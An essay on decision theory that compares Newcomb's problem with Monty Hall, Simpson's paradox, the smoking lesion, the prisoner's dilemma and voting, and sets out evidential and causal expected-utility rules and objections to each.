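You can test the Monty Hall problem with a friend and three playing cards. Someone who thinks the chances are even would expect a person who always switches to win about 50 games in 100, while vos Savant would expect about 67, so the result will surprise one of them. In Newcomb's problem, both sides agree on what the inclination simulation will show and on what the coin simulation will show. Lewis took both boxes even though he knew that one-boxers would end up richer, so a program in which they do would tell him nothing new.

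The Monty Hall problem also involves no conflict between the evidential and causal rules. If you pick door 1 and the host opens door 3 under the standard rules, the chance that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3 whether you switch or stay. Your decision doesn't move the car or give you more evidence about where it is. Switching is the better choice under both rules, and people who get the problem wrong have miscalculated the chance.

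People who agree on the chances for each door in the Monty Hall problem can still disagree about what to do when a predictor like Newcomb's is added. Suppose the car is worth $30,000, and that yesterday a predictor forecast whether you would switch. If it expected you to stay with your first door, it put $1,000,000 in your bank account, which you can't check until after the show. It is right about 90 percent of the people who switch and 90 percent of those who stay. Switching raises your chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3, which is worth an extra $10,000 on average, and it can't take money out of your account. Under the causal rule, you should therefore switch. Under the evidential rule, you should stay, because staying has an expected payoff of $910,000 and switching $120,000.

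The correlations in the two puzzles also arise in opposite ways. Neufeld and Finnestad describe computer scientist Judea Pearl's diagram of the Monty Hall problem. Your pick and the car's location are unrelated, but both affect which door the host opens. Once he opens door 3, your pick becomes evidence about the car, which is behind door 2 with probability 2/3 if you picked door 1, and behind door 1 with probability 2/3 if you picked door 2. People find this hard to accept because they expect two things to be correlated only if one causes the other or they share a cause. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the choice match for the more familiar reason that they share a cause. Both sides already accept that your choice can be evidence about the box without affecting it, so the surprising lesson of the Monty Hall problem doesn't help either of them.

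One-boxers could try to find the mistake in two-boxing by looking at a related puzzle. Three prisoners, A, B and C, know that a monarch will free one of them, chosen at random. A plans to ask the guard to name one of the others who will not go free. He reasons that if B won't be freed, his own chance of going free is 1/2, and if C won't be freed, it is also 1/2. At least one of them won't be freed, so he concludes that his chance is already 1/2. But it is still 1/3. The two-boxer seems to reason the same way when she says she will be $1,000 better off if the box is full and $1,000 better off if it is empty.

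The prisoner goes wrong because his two cases overlap. If he goes free, neither B nor C does, so he counts his own release in both cases. The cases in Newcomb's problem don't overlap, because the opaque box can't be both full and empty. A one-boxer therefore needs a different objection to reasoning by cases.

*Using code for Newcomb's problem* compares two-boxing to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. The comparison describes the figures well. Two-boxers have $1,000 more than one-boxers both among visitors with full boxes and among visitors with empty boxes, yet one-boxers are much richer overall. The post argues that two-boxers go wrong by dividing people by the prediction. It also treats it as suspicious that, at 99 percent accuracy, about 99 times as many one-boxers as two-boxers have full boxes, so the program can't compare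 the two lists entry by entry. But researchers often compare the averages of groups of very different sizes.

Simpson's paradox doesn't always mean you should go by the combined figures. Suppose ambulances take most of the severe cases to one hospital and most of the mild ones to another.

| | Severe cases who survive | Mild cases who survive | All patients who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Hospital | 630 of 900 (70%) | 99 of 100 (99%) | 729 of 1,000 (73%) |
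| Valley Hospital | 60 of 100 (60%) | 855 of 900 (95%) | 915 of 1,000 (92%) |

If these figures reflect how good the treatment is, you should go to City Hospital, however ill you are. Its overall survival rate is lower only because it treats sicker people. Two-boxers would say that a full box is like a mild illness, because it is already settled and makes the people who have it do better. The comparison is not exact, since your choice of hospital isn't necessarily a sign of how ill you are. Still, it shows that you can't decide whether to use the subgroups or the total just by pointing out a Simpson reversal.

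People tend to replace Newcomb's problem with an easier one. The Wayward Axolotl's *How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox* (2025) describes a substitute for each side. In the one-boxer's version, there are two buttons, and the experimenter tells you that people who pressed one received $1,000 while people who pressed the other received $1,000,000. In the two-boxer's version, a clear box holds $1,000, a black box holds an unknown amount, and there is no predictor. Both are easy because the first version hides the order of events and the second leaves out the predictor's record. Coelho similarly says that people making any analogy to Newcomb's problem keep the features they consider essential and change the rest. A one-boxer who thinks only the odds matter will naturally compare it to Monty Hall.

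The Wayward Axolotl prefers to compare Newcomb's problem to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, which nobody can settle by insisting that it is a rabbit. But a person in front of the boxes has to choose, while someone looking at the drawing doesn't. The writer considers two-boxing more rational but denies that this solves the paradox, because the point of a philosophical paradox is to make people think about the concepts behind it. In *What's in the BOX?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Very Bad Wizards about both puzzles, the hosts introduced Monty Hall as something that very clever people get wrong and put Newcomb's problem "in a different category", though they weren't sure which.

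### How opinion has moved

Experts now agree on the answer to the Monty Hall problem under its standard rules. Textbooks teach it, and anyone can check it. A few people still disagree. *Scientific American*'s *Let's make a deal* recounts that when the magazine published an article on the problem, a retired professor of statistics wrote in to call it "nonsense".

Philosophers have not reached similar agreement about Newcomb's problem. In 2009, Chalmers and David Bourget ran a large survey of professional philosophers, the PhilPapers survey, in which 31.4 percent accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes and 21.3 percent toward taking one. When they repeated the survey in 2020, the figures were 39.0 percent and 31.2 percent. Both answers gained support because fewer people gave other responses, such as that they were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists in decision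 theory favor two boxes more strongly than philosophers in general, but a minority take one.

*Guardian* readers leaned slightly the other way. In a 2016 poll, nearly 32,000 of them voted, and 53.5 percent took one box while 46.5 percent took both. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the public, and the votes don't show how many suspected a trick or pictured a predictor that fills the box after the choice.

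Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment gives clearer evidence because the participants knew how often earlier one-boxers and two-boxers had found the large prize. Those figures implied an expected payoff of 230 points for one box and 62.5 for both, yet 14 of the 40 participants took both. The participants disagreed even though they had the probabilities, but the experiment doesn't show whether they used them.

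The boxes were a bonus round after a series of computer games played for points, and the results of those games suggest why many participants took one box. Some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player could cooperate or defect. Participants cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16 percent when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know what the other player had done. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people often fail to think through the possible cases when they are uncertain, and that some act as if their own choice could influence what the other player has already done.

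A defender of the evidential rule could explain the same pattern differently. If you don't know what the other player did, your own choice may be a sign of what people like you tend to do, and it stops being a useful sign once you find out. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict more cooperation under uncertainty. An experimenter could distinguish them by varying how similar the other player seemed. Someone who treats cooperating as evidence should cooperate less with a player who seems to have nothing in common with them.

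The lasting disagreement doesn't show that both sides are right or that the question is ambiguous. One side may have been wrong for more than fifty years, and the letters to vos Savant show that confident, qualified people can make mistakes. People can also understand a question in the same way and still weigh the reasons differently. Survey shares are poor evidence of which answer is correct, since a poll of mathematicians in the autumn of 1990 might well have gone against switching.

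But the disagreement is evidence against the hope that a calculation alone can settle Newcomb's problem. The evidential calculation takes a few lines, and Nozick's readers have had it since 1969. Two-boxers who have studied the problem can do it, and one-boxers like Ahmed can do the causal calculation. The professor who wrote to vos Savant gave up his answer because he cared about the chance of winning the car and had got it wrong. Lewis could have been persuaded in the same way only if someone had shown that taking both boxes failed by a standard he already accepted, and he never accepted the average winnings of one-boxers as that standard.

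## The same structure in decisions without a predictor

Lewis took both boxes because he judged an act by what it causes. When Nozick published the puzzle in 1969, the formula for expected payoff that most philosophers knew didn't include causation. By 1981 they had a second formula that included it, and Newcomb's problem was one of the main reasons they developed it. Whether this makes the puzzle informative depends on whether anyone needs the second formula for decisions that nobody is predicting.

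### Two kinds of expected utility

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from how people ordinarily weigh a major decision, by asking what would happen if they performed each act. "If I took one box, I would get a million" is a counterfactual, and its probability can differ from the probability that you get a million *given* that you take one box. You can therefore calculate expected utility (utility is a number for how much you value an outcome) in two ways, weighting each outcome's utility either by the outcome's probability given the act, as Jeffrey did, or by the probability that it would occur if you performed the act.

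If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the probability that the box is full given that you take one box is 0.9. But the probability that the box would be full if you took one box is p, your probability that it is already full. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) credits this step to Stalnaker, who argued in 1972 that a decision can't cause its own prediction. So the probability that the predictor would have expected one-boxing, if you took one box, should equal the unconditional probability that the predictor expected it.

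Gibbard and Harper also gave a case without a predictor. King David wants to send for Bathsheba, another man's wife, but fears a revolt. He has read that charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom lose their thrones, while uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often do. Their injustice doesn't cause the revolts. Their sneaky, ignoble bearing does, and a king can't change that as an adult. David doesn't know whether he is charismatic. Sending for Bathsheba would be bad news about his charisma, so the evidential calculation advises against it, but it wouldn't make a revolt more likely, so the causal calculation favors it. (The example leaves aside whether he would be doing wrong.)

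The causal calculation depends on how you read "would". *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a woman who insists on eight hours' sleep, and who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. You could truly say that if she had got up at six, she would have gone to bed at ten. On this reading, the past is adjusted to fit the act, and applying it to the boxes gives the one-boxer's figures. The paper allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the other reading, which holds the past fixed. Their stipulation settles which number the formula produces, but people can still disagree about whether you should choose by that number.

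Lewis's version, in his *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), doesn't put a counterfactual into the formula. He starts with what he calls dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things you care about depend, and don't depend, on what you do now. If K stands for such a hypothesis and A for an act, the causal expected utility of A is

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A and K),

where C(K) is your probability for K, V(A and K) is the value of doing A if K is true, and Σ means that you add up the results for every K. The evidential formula is the same except that it replaces C(K) with C(K given A), your probability for K on the supposition that you do A.

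The formula gives the same weights to every act but still counts what the acts do, because each K already includes their effects. Suppose the student deciding whether to study for tomorrow's exam gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that she will pass only if she studies, 0.3 to passing either way and 0.2 to failing either way. Her chance of passing is then 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the formula counts the whole benefit of studying. Now suppose that gifted students, who would pass either way, also tend to study more. If she raised the 0.3 because she was about to study, she would be treating studying as a cause of her gift when it is only evidence of it. Lewis uses the unconditional probability to prevent this.

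Other philosophers wrote their own versions of causal decision theory. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* compares those of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Howard Sobel and James Joyce. It finds that all but Skyrms's explicitly use counterfactuals, and that Skyrms accepted a restatement of his that does. The versions differ in details, but all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

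### Observing and intervening

Statisticians make a similar distinction between observing that something has happened and intervening to make it happen. They can state it exactly with a causal model, a list of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. For the 500 cautious and 500 bold visitors, whose temperament is all the predictor can see, the model needs four equations:

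- temperament depends on chance
- prediction = one-boxing for the cautious, two-boxing for the bold
- choice depends on temperament and chance
- payoff = $1,000,000 if the prediction is one-boxing, plus $1,000 if the choice is both boxes.

To observe one-boxing, you keep the equations as they are and look only at the visitors who took one box. To intervene, you replace the equation for the choice with "one box" for everybody, leaving temperaments and predictions unchanged. One-boxing comes out $799,000 ahead when you observe and $1,000 behind when you intervene, as it did in the inclination and coin simulations.

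*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* uses this difference to define the two theories. The evidential rule picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who do a. The causal rule picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention made everyone do a.

The paper then turns the English statement of Newcomb's problem into a model. In the story, the act can't affect the prediction, because the prediction comes first, and the prediction can't affect the act, because you don't know what it was. It is less clear whether the decision theory you follow affects the prediction. If the predictor uses only your age, sex and education, it probably doesn't. If the predictor also studies your eye movements, body language and brain activity, your theory may affect what it observes and therefore what it predicts.

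This link matters for a question that the paper puts in the mouth of a policy-maker, who could use education or regulation to get a whole population to follow one theory. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if everyone follows the causal theory instead of the evidential one. Following the causal theory then gains each person the visible sum, x, and costs them Δ times the hidden sum, z, on average. The causal theory does better if

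Δ < x/z,

which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor uses birthplace and height, so that Δ is 0, people do $1,000 better with the causal theory. If the new lessons raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, they do $799,000 worse.

The English statement leaves out a fact here, and two people who fill it in differently will recommend different lessons, but they will be answering the question about policy. In every version of the model, the act has no effect on the prediction, so someone who has already reached the table gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. A one-boxer like Ahmed can accept the whole model and still choose by the observed averages.

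### The smoking lesion

Ahmed describes a woman called Susan who is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, unlike in ours, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 have the lesion.

| | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
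| Without the lesion | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Suppose also that the pleasure of smoking has a value of 10 for Susan and cancer has a value of −1,000. By the evidential calculation, smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −490 and abstaining has −0.2 × 1,000 = −200, so she should abstain. By the causal calculation, she has an even chance of having the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 35 percent whatever she does. Smoking then has an expected utility of −340 and abstaining −350, so she should smoke.

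Statisticians would call a common cause like the lesion a confounder. Susan's decision has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with cancer in place of the empty box and the pleasure of smoking in place of the $1,000. But while people disagree about Newcomb's problem, Neal knows of nobody who thinks that Susan should abstain. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out the argument that two-boxers draw from this. They argue that abstaining is clearly irrational and that one-boxing is irrational by analogy, because you can't fill the box by leaving the $1,000, just as Susan can't remove the lesion by not smoking.

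The philosopher Ellery Eells defended the evidential rule in the early 1980s. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. Suppose it does so through a craving, or "tickle", which 400 of the 500 people with the lesion feel, and 100 of the 500 without it. Once Susan notices that she has the craving, she should put her chance of cancer at 50 percent. She learns nothing more about the lesion from whether she then gives in to the craving. Smoking now has an expected utility of −490 and abstaining −500, so she should smoke under the evidential rule too. This "tickle defense" works whenever a common cause acts on your choice only through your beliefs and desires, and you know what those are.

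Neal finds the defense "too clever" and doubts that it explains why nearly everyone would smoke. People may be applying the causal rule by intuition, with the craving added afterward so that the explanation doesn't rely on causes. Ahmed, who defends the evidential rule, thinks that a person who can feel a tickle isn't in a true smoking-lesion case. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) attributes more general attempts to repair the evidential rule to Jeffrey, Eells and Huw Price. These let people reconsider partway through a decision in light of what they were about to do, and the paper judges them largely unsuccessful.

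The tickle defense wouldn't apply if the lesion affected how people reason instead of what they want. Neal imagines a world in which everybody enjoys smoking and knows the statistics. Smokers and abstainers then differ only in the rule they follow, and people with the lesion tend to follow the causal rule. You can't tell in advance from a craving which rule you follow, so you find out by reaching a decision.

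Both Eells and Ahmed dismissed this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, so it couldn't be working through their views on decision theory. Neal replies that we can suppose everybody has heard of it, though he admits that his story is rather implausible. Eells argued that rational people all use the correct rule, whether or not they have a lesion. But people do make mistakes about decision theory, since either the one-boxers or the two-boxers have been wrong for decades.

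Neal adds that in his version someone following the evidential rule would pay to find out whether they have the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. With the figures in the table, though, Susan would refuse even a free test if she followed the rule, because abstaining without a test has an expected utility of −200, while taking the test and then smoking has −340 on average. The same happens with Pollock's gene. A two-boxer will find refusing a free test just as hard to accept as paying for one.

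The smoking lesion therefore shows that the two calculations can favor different choices without a predictor, but the ordinary form of the story is a weak example of people having to choose between the calculations. If the lesion works through desire, both calculations favor the same choice for a person who knows her own desires.

### Two people who are alike

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis claims that the much better-known prisoners' dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Neal gives an example in which Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer and are about to flee to different countries. The payment system won't let them pay themselves, so each has authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the last morning, a policy change allows each of them to cancel the payment she authorized and send herself $1,000. They can't communicate, they care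 only about their own money, and they will never meet again.

| Alice's payoff | Sue leaves her payment alone | Sue cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves her payment alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice cancels it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Canceling gains Alice $1,000 whatever Sue does, so the causal rule favors it. But if the two women think alike, Alice's choice is evidence of Sue's. Lewis regarded each as a simulation of the other, perhaps not a very good one, and held that it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the likeness to make a prediction. The evidential rule favors cooperating if the average of two probabilities is above 0.5005: that Sue cooperates given that Alice does, and that Sue cancels given that Alice does. The same threshold applies to Nozick's predictor.

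A slight resemblance is enough. Suppose Alice's knowledge of people like Sue and herself is equivalent to having watched 20 of them, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice adds one more case, so she should put Sue's chance of cooperating at 11/21 if she cooperates and 10/21 if she cancels. The difference is worth about $47,600 to her, far more than the $1,000. Neal calculates that it stays above $1,000 until she has the equivalent of about 1,000 cases, because by then one more hardly changes her estimate.

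Bermúdez denies that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems. He says that a player in a strategic game by definition doesn't know what the other will choose, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice is evidence of the prediction. Neal calls this "merely a terminological dispute", and Chalmers's test supports him. If you ban the names of both puzzles, Alice still has to decide whether her own choice is evidence about Sue's and, if it is, whether to act on it. Bermúdez also asks how a rational person could come to hold probabilities that make their own choice evidence in this way. That challenge isn't about terms, and it applies to Alice too. If she knows her own motives and thinks Sue's choice depends only on motives like them, her choice gives her no further evidence about Sue's.

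Ahmed answers that Alice may think she and Sue share a way of deliberating whose outcome is partly a matter of chance. She can know everything she wants and believes, and even which way she is leaning, without knowing what she will decide. Until she decides, either decision would be evidence of Sue's. Neal accepts this account but finds it odd coming from Ahmed, who ruled out a lesion that works in much the same way.

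### A forecast that isn't about you

Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks the individual prediction found in Newcomb's problem. If Sue's choice is a fair guide to what her fellow embezzler Alice will do, it is an equally good guide to what any similar embezzler will do. He compares the dilemma to what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody.

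Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto, and the predictor has found out what most of them would do. If most would take one box, the predictor puts the million in every opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty. You know that 80 percent would make the same choice, but not which choice. If you initially think both possibilities equally likely and consider yourself typical, your own choice will match the majority's with probability 0.8. The evidential rule therefore recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $800,000, against $201,000 for taking both. The predictor that Stalnaker first imagined also made the same forecast for everyone, but you already knew what that forecast was, so the rule recommended taking both boxes.

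In Toronto, nobody can challenge the two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich, because they always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The boxes are either full for everyone or empty for everyone. If they are full, the two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and the one-boxers with $1,000,000. If they are empty, the two-boxers leave with $1,000 and the one-boxers with nothing. The two-boxers end up richer in every other city too, even though they expect to be poor and the one-boxers expect to be rich.

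A one-boxer could ask for results from more than one city. Suppose the predictor visits ten cities, with 100 participants in each, and one-boxers make up 80 percent of participants in five cities and 20 percent in the others. Of the 500 one-boxers, 400 live where the boxes are full, so one-boxers average $800,000. Only 100 of the 500 two-boxers live there, so two-boxers average $201,000. The argument from wealth therefore applies again when you combine the cities. Neal sees the same pattern for embezzlers from several groups, and says that you should still defect because you can't choose which group you belong to. The impersonal problem doesn't involve anyone reading your mind, which may help people who were confused by that idea, but it doesn't give Ahmed a new reason to change his rule.

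Voting is the closest real-life example of this kind of decision. Ahmed compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, and Neal compares it to the impersonal problem. Suppose a referendum passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. You would gain $1,000 if it passed, and going to vote would take time you value at $5. One vote in a large electorate has almost no chance of changing the result, so if you care only about your own gain, you should stay at home according to the causal rule.

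Your vote may still be evidence about other people. Suppose you think you are typical, and your knowledge of the rest of the electorate is equivalent to a poll of 1,000 people, half of whom will turn out and vote yes. By the method used for Alice, your probability that the referendum passes should be about 51.3 percent if you vote and 48.7 percent if you don't. That difference is worth about $25 to you, so you should vote under the evidential rule.

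Some readers may prefer the evidential answer here because they think people ought to vote. Neal describes another election in which that answer can be not to vote. You are tolerant, which inclines people toward the liberal candidate, and conscientious, which inclines them toward the conservative one. On balance, you support the liberal. But you decide whether to vote in the way that conscientious people do, so if you vote, you should expect more of them to vote too, and most of them support the conservative. The evidential rule can therefore advise you not to vote because your voting would be evidence of more votes for the conservative. Neal finds this bizarre. An evidentialist could accept it, as Ahmed accepts other unwelcome results, but it suggests that the evidential answer in the first election was appealing partly because people approve of voting.

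Most voters are probably not in either situation. They may care about what happens to other people, and Neal notes that Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) showed this can make voting worthwhile on causal grounds alone. The chance of deciding an election falls as the electorate grows, but the number of people who would benefit rises. Someone who votes because the polling station is next door also knows the motive behind her choice (her "tickle"), and her vote is poor evidence about people who live farther away.

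### Trouble for the causal rule

The smoking lesion is a problem for the evidential rule. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), the philosopher Andy Egan looked for cases that are a problem for the causal rule. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would rather live with psychopaths than die.

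Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, that dying is worth −90, and that leaving things as they are is worth 0. He thinks it unlikely that he will press the button, and puts the probability that he is a psychopath at 5 percent. Given that he presses it, the probability is 95 percent. Pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, so the causal rule uses the 5 percent:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = +5.

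The causal rule recommends pressing. On the evidential calculation, the expected value of pressing is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85. Egan reports that nearly everyone agrees Paul shouldn't press. He says the causal rule goes wrong because it holds fixed the opinions Paul had before he chose, even though Paul knows that pressing would change them.

Joyce replies that a causal theorist can take account of such changes while deliberating. If Paul finds himself leaning toward the button, he has learned something about himself and should recalculate. If the probability that he is a psychopath is q, the expected utility of pressing is 10 − 100q, which is negative when q is above 0.1. Paul would then lean away from the button, q would fall, and pressing would look attractive again. He might settle where q is 0.1 and the two acts have equal expected utility. That is better than a recommendation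 to press, but it won't satisfy people who think he plainly shouldn't press.

This doesn't happen to a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. Egan's case has no dominant act, so the probabilities matter, and Paul's own decision keeps changing them.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) brings back a predictor and describes a sale in which the causal rule loses money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is correct with probability 0.75.

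| What the seller expected | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys, it contains the money only if she was wrong about him, so he gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average and loses 25 cents. Under the evidential rule, he should buy neither. But at least one box is sure to contain $3, so before he chooses, he must give one of them at least a one-half probability of being full. Under the causal rule, that box is worth at least $1.50, more than its $1 price, so he should buy it. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that it is probably empty.

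They then turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that otherwise he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so if he follows the causal rule, he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of deals that a person accepts one at a time although together they are sure to cost him money. Wells's player similarly pays a fee to avoid seeing the light, but that player follows the evidential rule.

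Oesterheld and Conitzer list five replies. A causal theorist could claim that nobody can set up the sale, that the sale is irrelevant to the theory, or that buying a box is acceptable. Failing that, she could modify the theory while keeping its preference for two-boxing, or give the theory up.

They answer the first reply by showing that the seller needs little skill. If she is right only 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will still think that one of them is worth at least $1.05, but what he buys will be worth 94.5 cents on average. People are at least that predictable even when they try not to be. One online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

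The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box, but the causal rule never requires this, since tossing a coin is no better than choosing the box he thinks more valuable. A seller who can see the toss could also respond by emptying both boxes. One reply to the charge of irrelevance is that anyone who can predict a causal theorist has a reason to sell him boxes, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no reason to give money away.

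Joyce's advice to Paul doesn't obviously stop the buyer from making the purchase. Suppose he leans toward box 1, concludes that it is probably empty, turns to box 2, and settles when both seem equally likely to be full. Each is then worth at least $1.50 to him, so he still buys. He would refuse only if he thought each box was less than one-third likely to be full, which is impossible when he knows that at least one of them is full.

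The fourth option gives two-boxers a better reply. The dominance argument for taking both boxes doesn't apply to the sale, because buying box 1 is worse than buying nothing if the seller expected you to buy it. A two-boxer can therefore take the extra $1,000 from Newcomb's predictor and refuse to deal with this seller without contradiction. But they would need a different rule to explain both decisions, which Lewis's formula was supposed to do.

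### Did anyone need the predictor?

People could distinguish evidence from influence without Newcomb's problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* traces its equations to linear models that economists and social scientists have used for almost a century. Medical researchers rely on the distinction whenever they randomize treatments. Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem also contains a case like the smoking lesion, in which someone deciding whether to go to graduate school may have inherited a gene that gives people a taste for academic life and makes them terribly ill in middle age. That case is enough to show that an act can indicate something it doesn't cause.

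Neal suspects that the prediction makes this harder to see, because people start to worry about whether their thoughts are free and overlook the common causes, which are easy to picture when there is just one lesion. He intends his impersonal problem to turn people's attention from the boxes back to the lesion. The confusion over trapdoors, simulations and perfect forecasts supports him, since a table of cancer rates would cause none of it.

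Even after a statistician tells Susan that 50 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers get cancer, and that smoking makes no difference, she still needs a rule for deciding which of these facts to act on. Hardly anyone noticed this need, because hardly anyone was tempted by the wrong fact. In Newcomb's problem, people who go by the causal figure usually leave with $1,000 while others leave with $1,000,000, and they have no craving to notice beforehand that would make the causal and correlational rules lead to the same choice. This led philosophers to write down the causal rule and then test it. Egan's button case has no predictor, and it exposes a difficulty in Lewis's formula that neither the lesion case nor a confounded medical study would have revealed.

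The two rules seem to recommend different choices less often in ordinary life than the size of the literature might suggest. Voting and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the most likely exceptions, but even there, for the rules to differ, the chooser must care only about her own gain, think of herself as typical, and know little about how the others will decide. For many people who don't meet all three conditions, both rules recommend the same choice.
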